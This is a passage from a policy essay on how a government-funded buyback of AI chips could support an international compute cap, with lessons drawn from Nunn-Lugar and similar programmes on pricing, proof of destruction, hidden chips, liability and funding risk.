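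Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing a claims procedure into the law. In 1984, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to go to arbitration over the value of their trade secrets before they could go to court. An appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that had no way to compensate companies for disclosing their trade secrets. For chips, the arbitrators would also need a valuation date, because the cap would push prices down. Owners would want the price from before the government announced the cap.

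### Which chips qualify, and for how much

No published proposal describes a working scheme, so its rules have to be inferred largely from the older programmes. The first rule to borrow is the Multilateral Fund's cut-off date, because without one people could buy chips just to sell them to the government. Suppose the scheme offers a fixed $31,250 per chip, the 2025 price of an H100, and the market price has since fallen by half. A dealer could buy 1,000 used chips for $15.6 million and sell them to the scheme for twice as much.

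To prevent this, the scheme should pay only for chips that their owners already had on a cut-off date before the offer was announced. Serial numbers and manufacturers' sales records could establish this for most chips, but not for smuggled ones, which a government most wants to find and whose holders have no honest paperwork. For those, the scheme could offer a single short amnesty for any chip made before the cut-off date, whoever holds it. The amnesty might need to pay above the market price, as the LessWrong post suggests. Dealers would make some money, but factories could not produce more chips that qualify.

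The price should then fall as the chip ages. If its value falls evenly to zero over four years, a one-year-old H100 is worth about $23,400, and 64 of them would cost $1.5 million. An owner who waits gets less, which encourages early sales. If the owner only has to move the chips to a monitored site, the scheme should pay for the move and any extra running costs, as the Multilateral Fund would. At $1,000 a chip, moving 64 would cost $64,000, so governments should generally prefer moving chips to buying them.

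### Payment and proof of destruction

Cash is simple, but the recipient can spend it on newer chips. The scheme could instead pay with computing time at a monitored site. A university that gives up a small cluster could then continue its permitted research, but could not use the site for banned training without the inspectors noticing. Aid in this form can still free some of the recipient's own money for chips, and the recipient may not want computing time. Letting it choose a somewhat smaller cash payment instead would reduce the risk of offering unwanted aid.

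Owners of chips that have to be destroyed might pass off broken chips as working ones, since the scheme would pay less for broken ones. Inspectors could match each chip to its serial number and run a short test before shredding it. The scheme would pay the owner only after inspectors issued the destruction certificate that the draft treaty requires. Russia burned rocket motors at Perm on similar terms. A technology company could wait for payment more easily than a Russian shipyard could in 1996.

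### New purchases and hidden chips

A buyback could even speed up AI development if owners can spend the payments on better chips. Under Nunn-Lugar, the United States could punish a recipient for replacing its weapons only by withholding aid. A chip scheme could have stronger enforcement if the countries that make the chips supported it, because they could refuse to sell replacements to anyone who had taken the money. The draft treaty would have inspectors track new chips from the factory to their installation at a declared site. Then a recipient could buy new chips legally only for monitored use. Without that tracking, the government would be paying to help owners upgrade, and it would do better not to offer the buyback. The system would also have to cover China's own chip factories.

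An owner might also sell its old chips and hide its best ones. The best safeguard is to compare the declared total with sales records and reward people who report undeclared chips. The scheme could also withhold part of each payment for a few years and cancel that part if inspectors find undeclared chips. This could work well against companies, because their employees may report what they know.

A subsidy would not stop a government that wants a secret project, because the project would be worth far more to it than the payment it would lose. Catching such a project takes inspections. The draft treaty requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

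### Liability and secret sites

Chips are much safer to handle than rocket fuel, so the main liability would probably be for leaks. An inspector who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could cost its owner billions of dollars. Musser notes that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets, which lose their protection once they become public. Russia took on nearly all the liability under Nunn-Lugar, but neither the United States nor China would do the same. A joint insurance fund with a fixed maximum payout would be more realistic, although no plausible maximum would fully compensate a leading AI company for losing its best model.

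Military and intelligence data centres would be harder still. Russia kept Americans out of most of its nuclear weapons complex, and the United States would presumably be no more open about its own intelligence computers. But chips, unlike missile silos, can be moved. A government could bring them from a secret site to a neutral one, where foreign inspectors would count and destroy them without learning where they came from. It would receive payment only for the chips destroyed. The inspectors would still not know how many remained at the secret site, so this method could get rid of some chips but could not verify a cap.

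### When one side changes its mind

Nunn-Lugar depended on a vote in Congress every year. George W. Bush's first budget, in early 2001, cut the Pentagon's threat reduction money by nearly 10 percent and took more than $100 million from the Energy Department's nonproliferation work, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new government could also cut the funding for a chip scheme, and recipients would consider that risk when deciding whether to join.

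Chips that have to be destroyed could be exchanged for money in small batches, as Russia and Ukraine exchanged warheads for reactor fuel. If the money stops, the owner keeps the remaining chips and has lost nothing. Monitoring needs a different arrangement, because it has to continue for as long as the cap does. The payers could deposit the money with an international fund at the start. At a return of 4 percent above inflation, an endowment of $4 billion to $17 billion would cover the $170 million to $660 million a year that resident inspectors might cost. Congress would find it much harder to take back money it had deposited than to skip a yearly payment.

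The recipient may also change its mind. Under the draft treaty, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and remove its covered chips or make them permanently inoperable. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China could refuse and start training, and losing the subsidy would hardly matter to either. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including kill switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips. Both governments would have to accept those options before payments began, while each still had something the other wanted.
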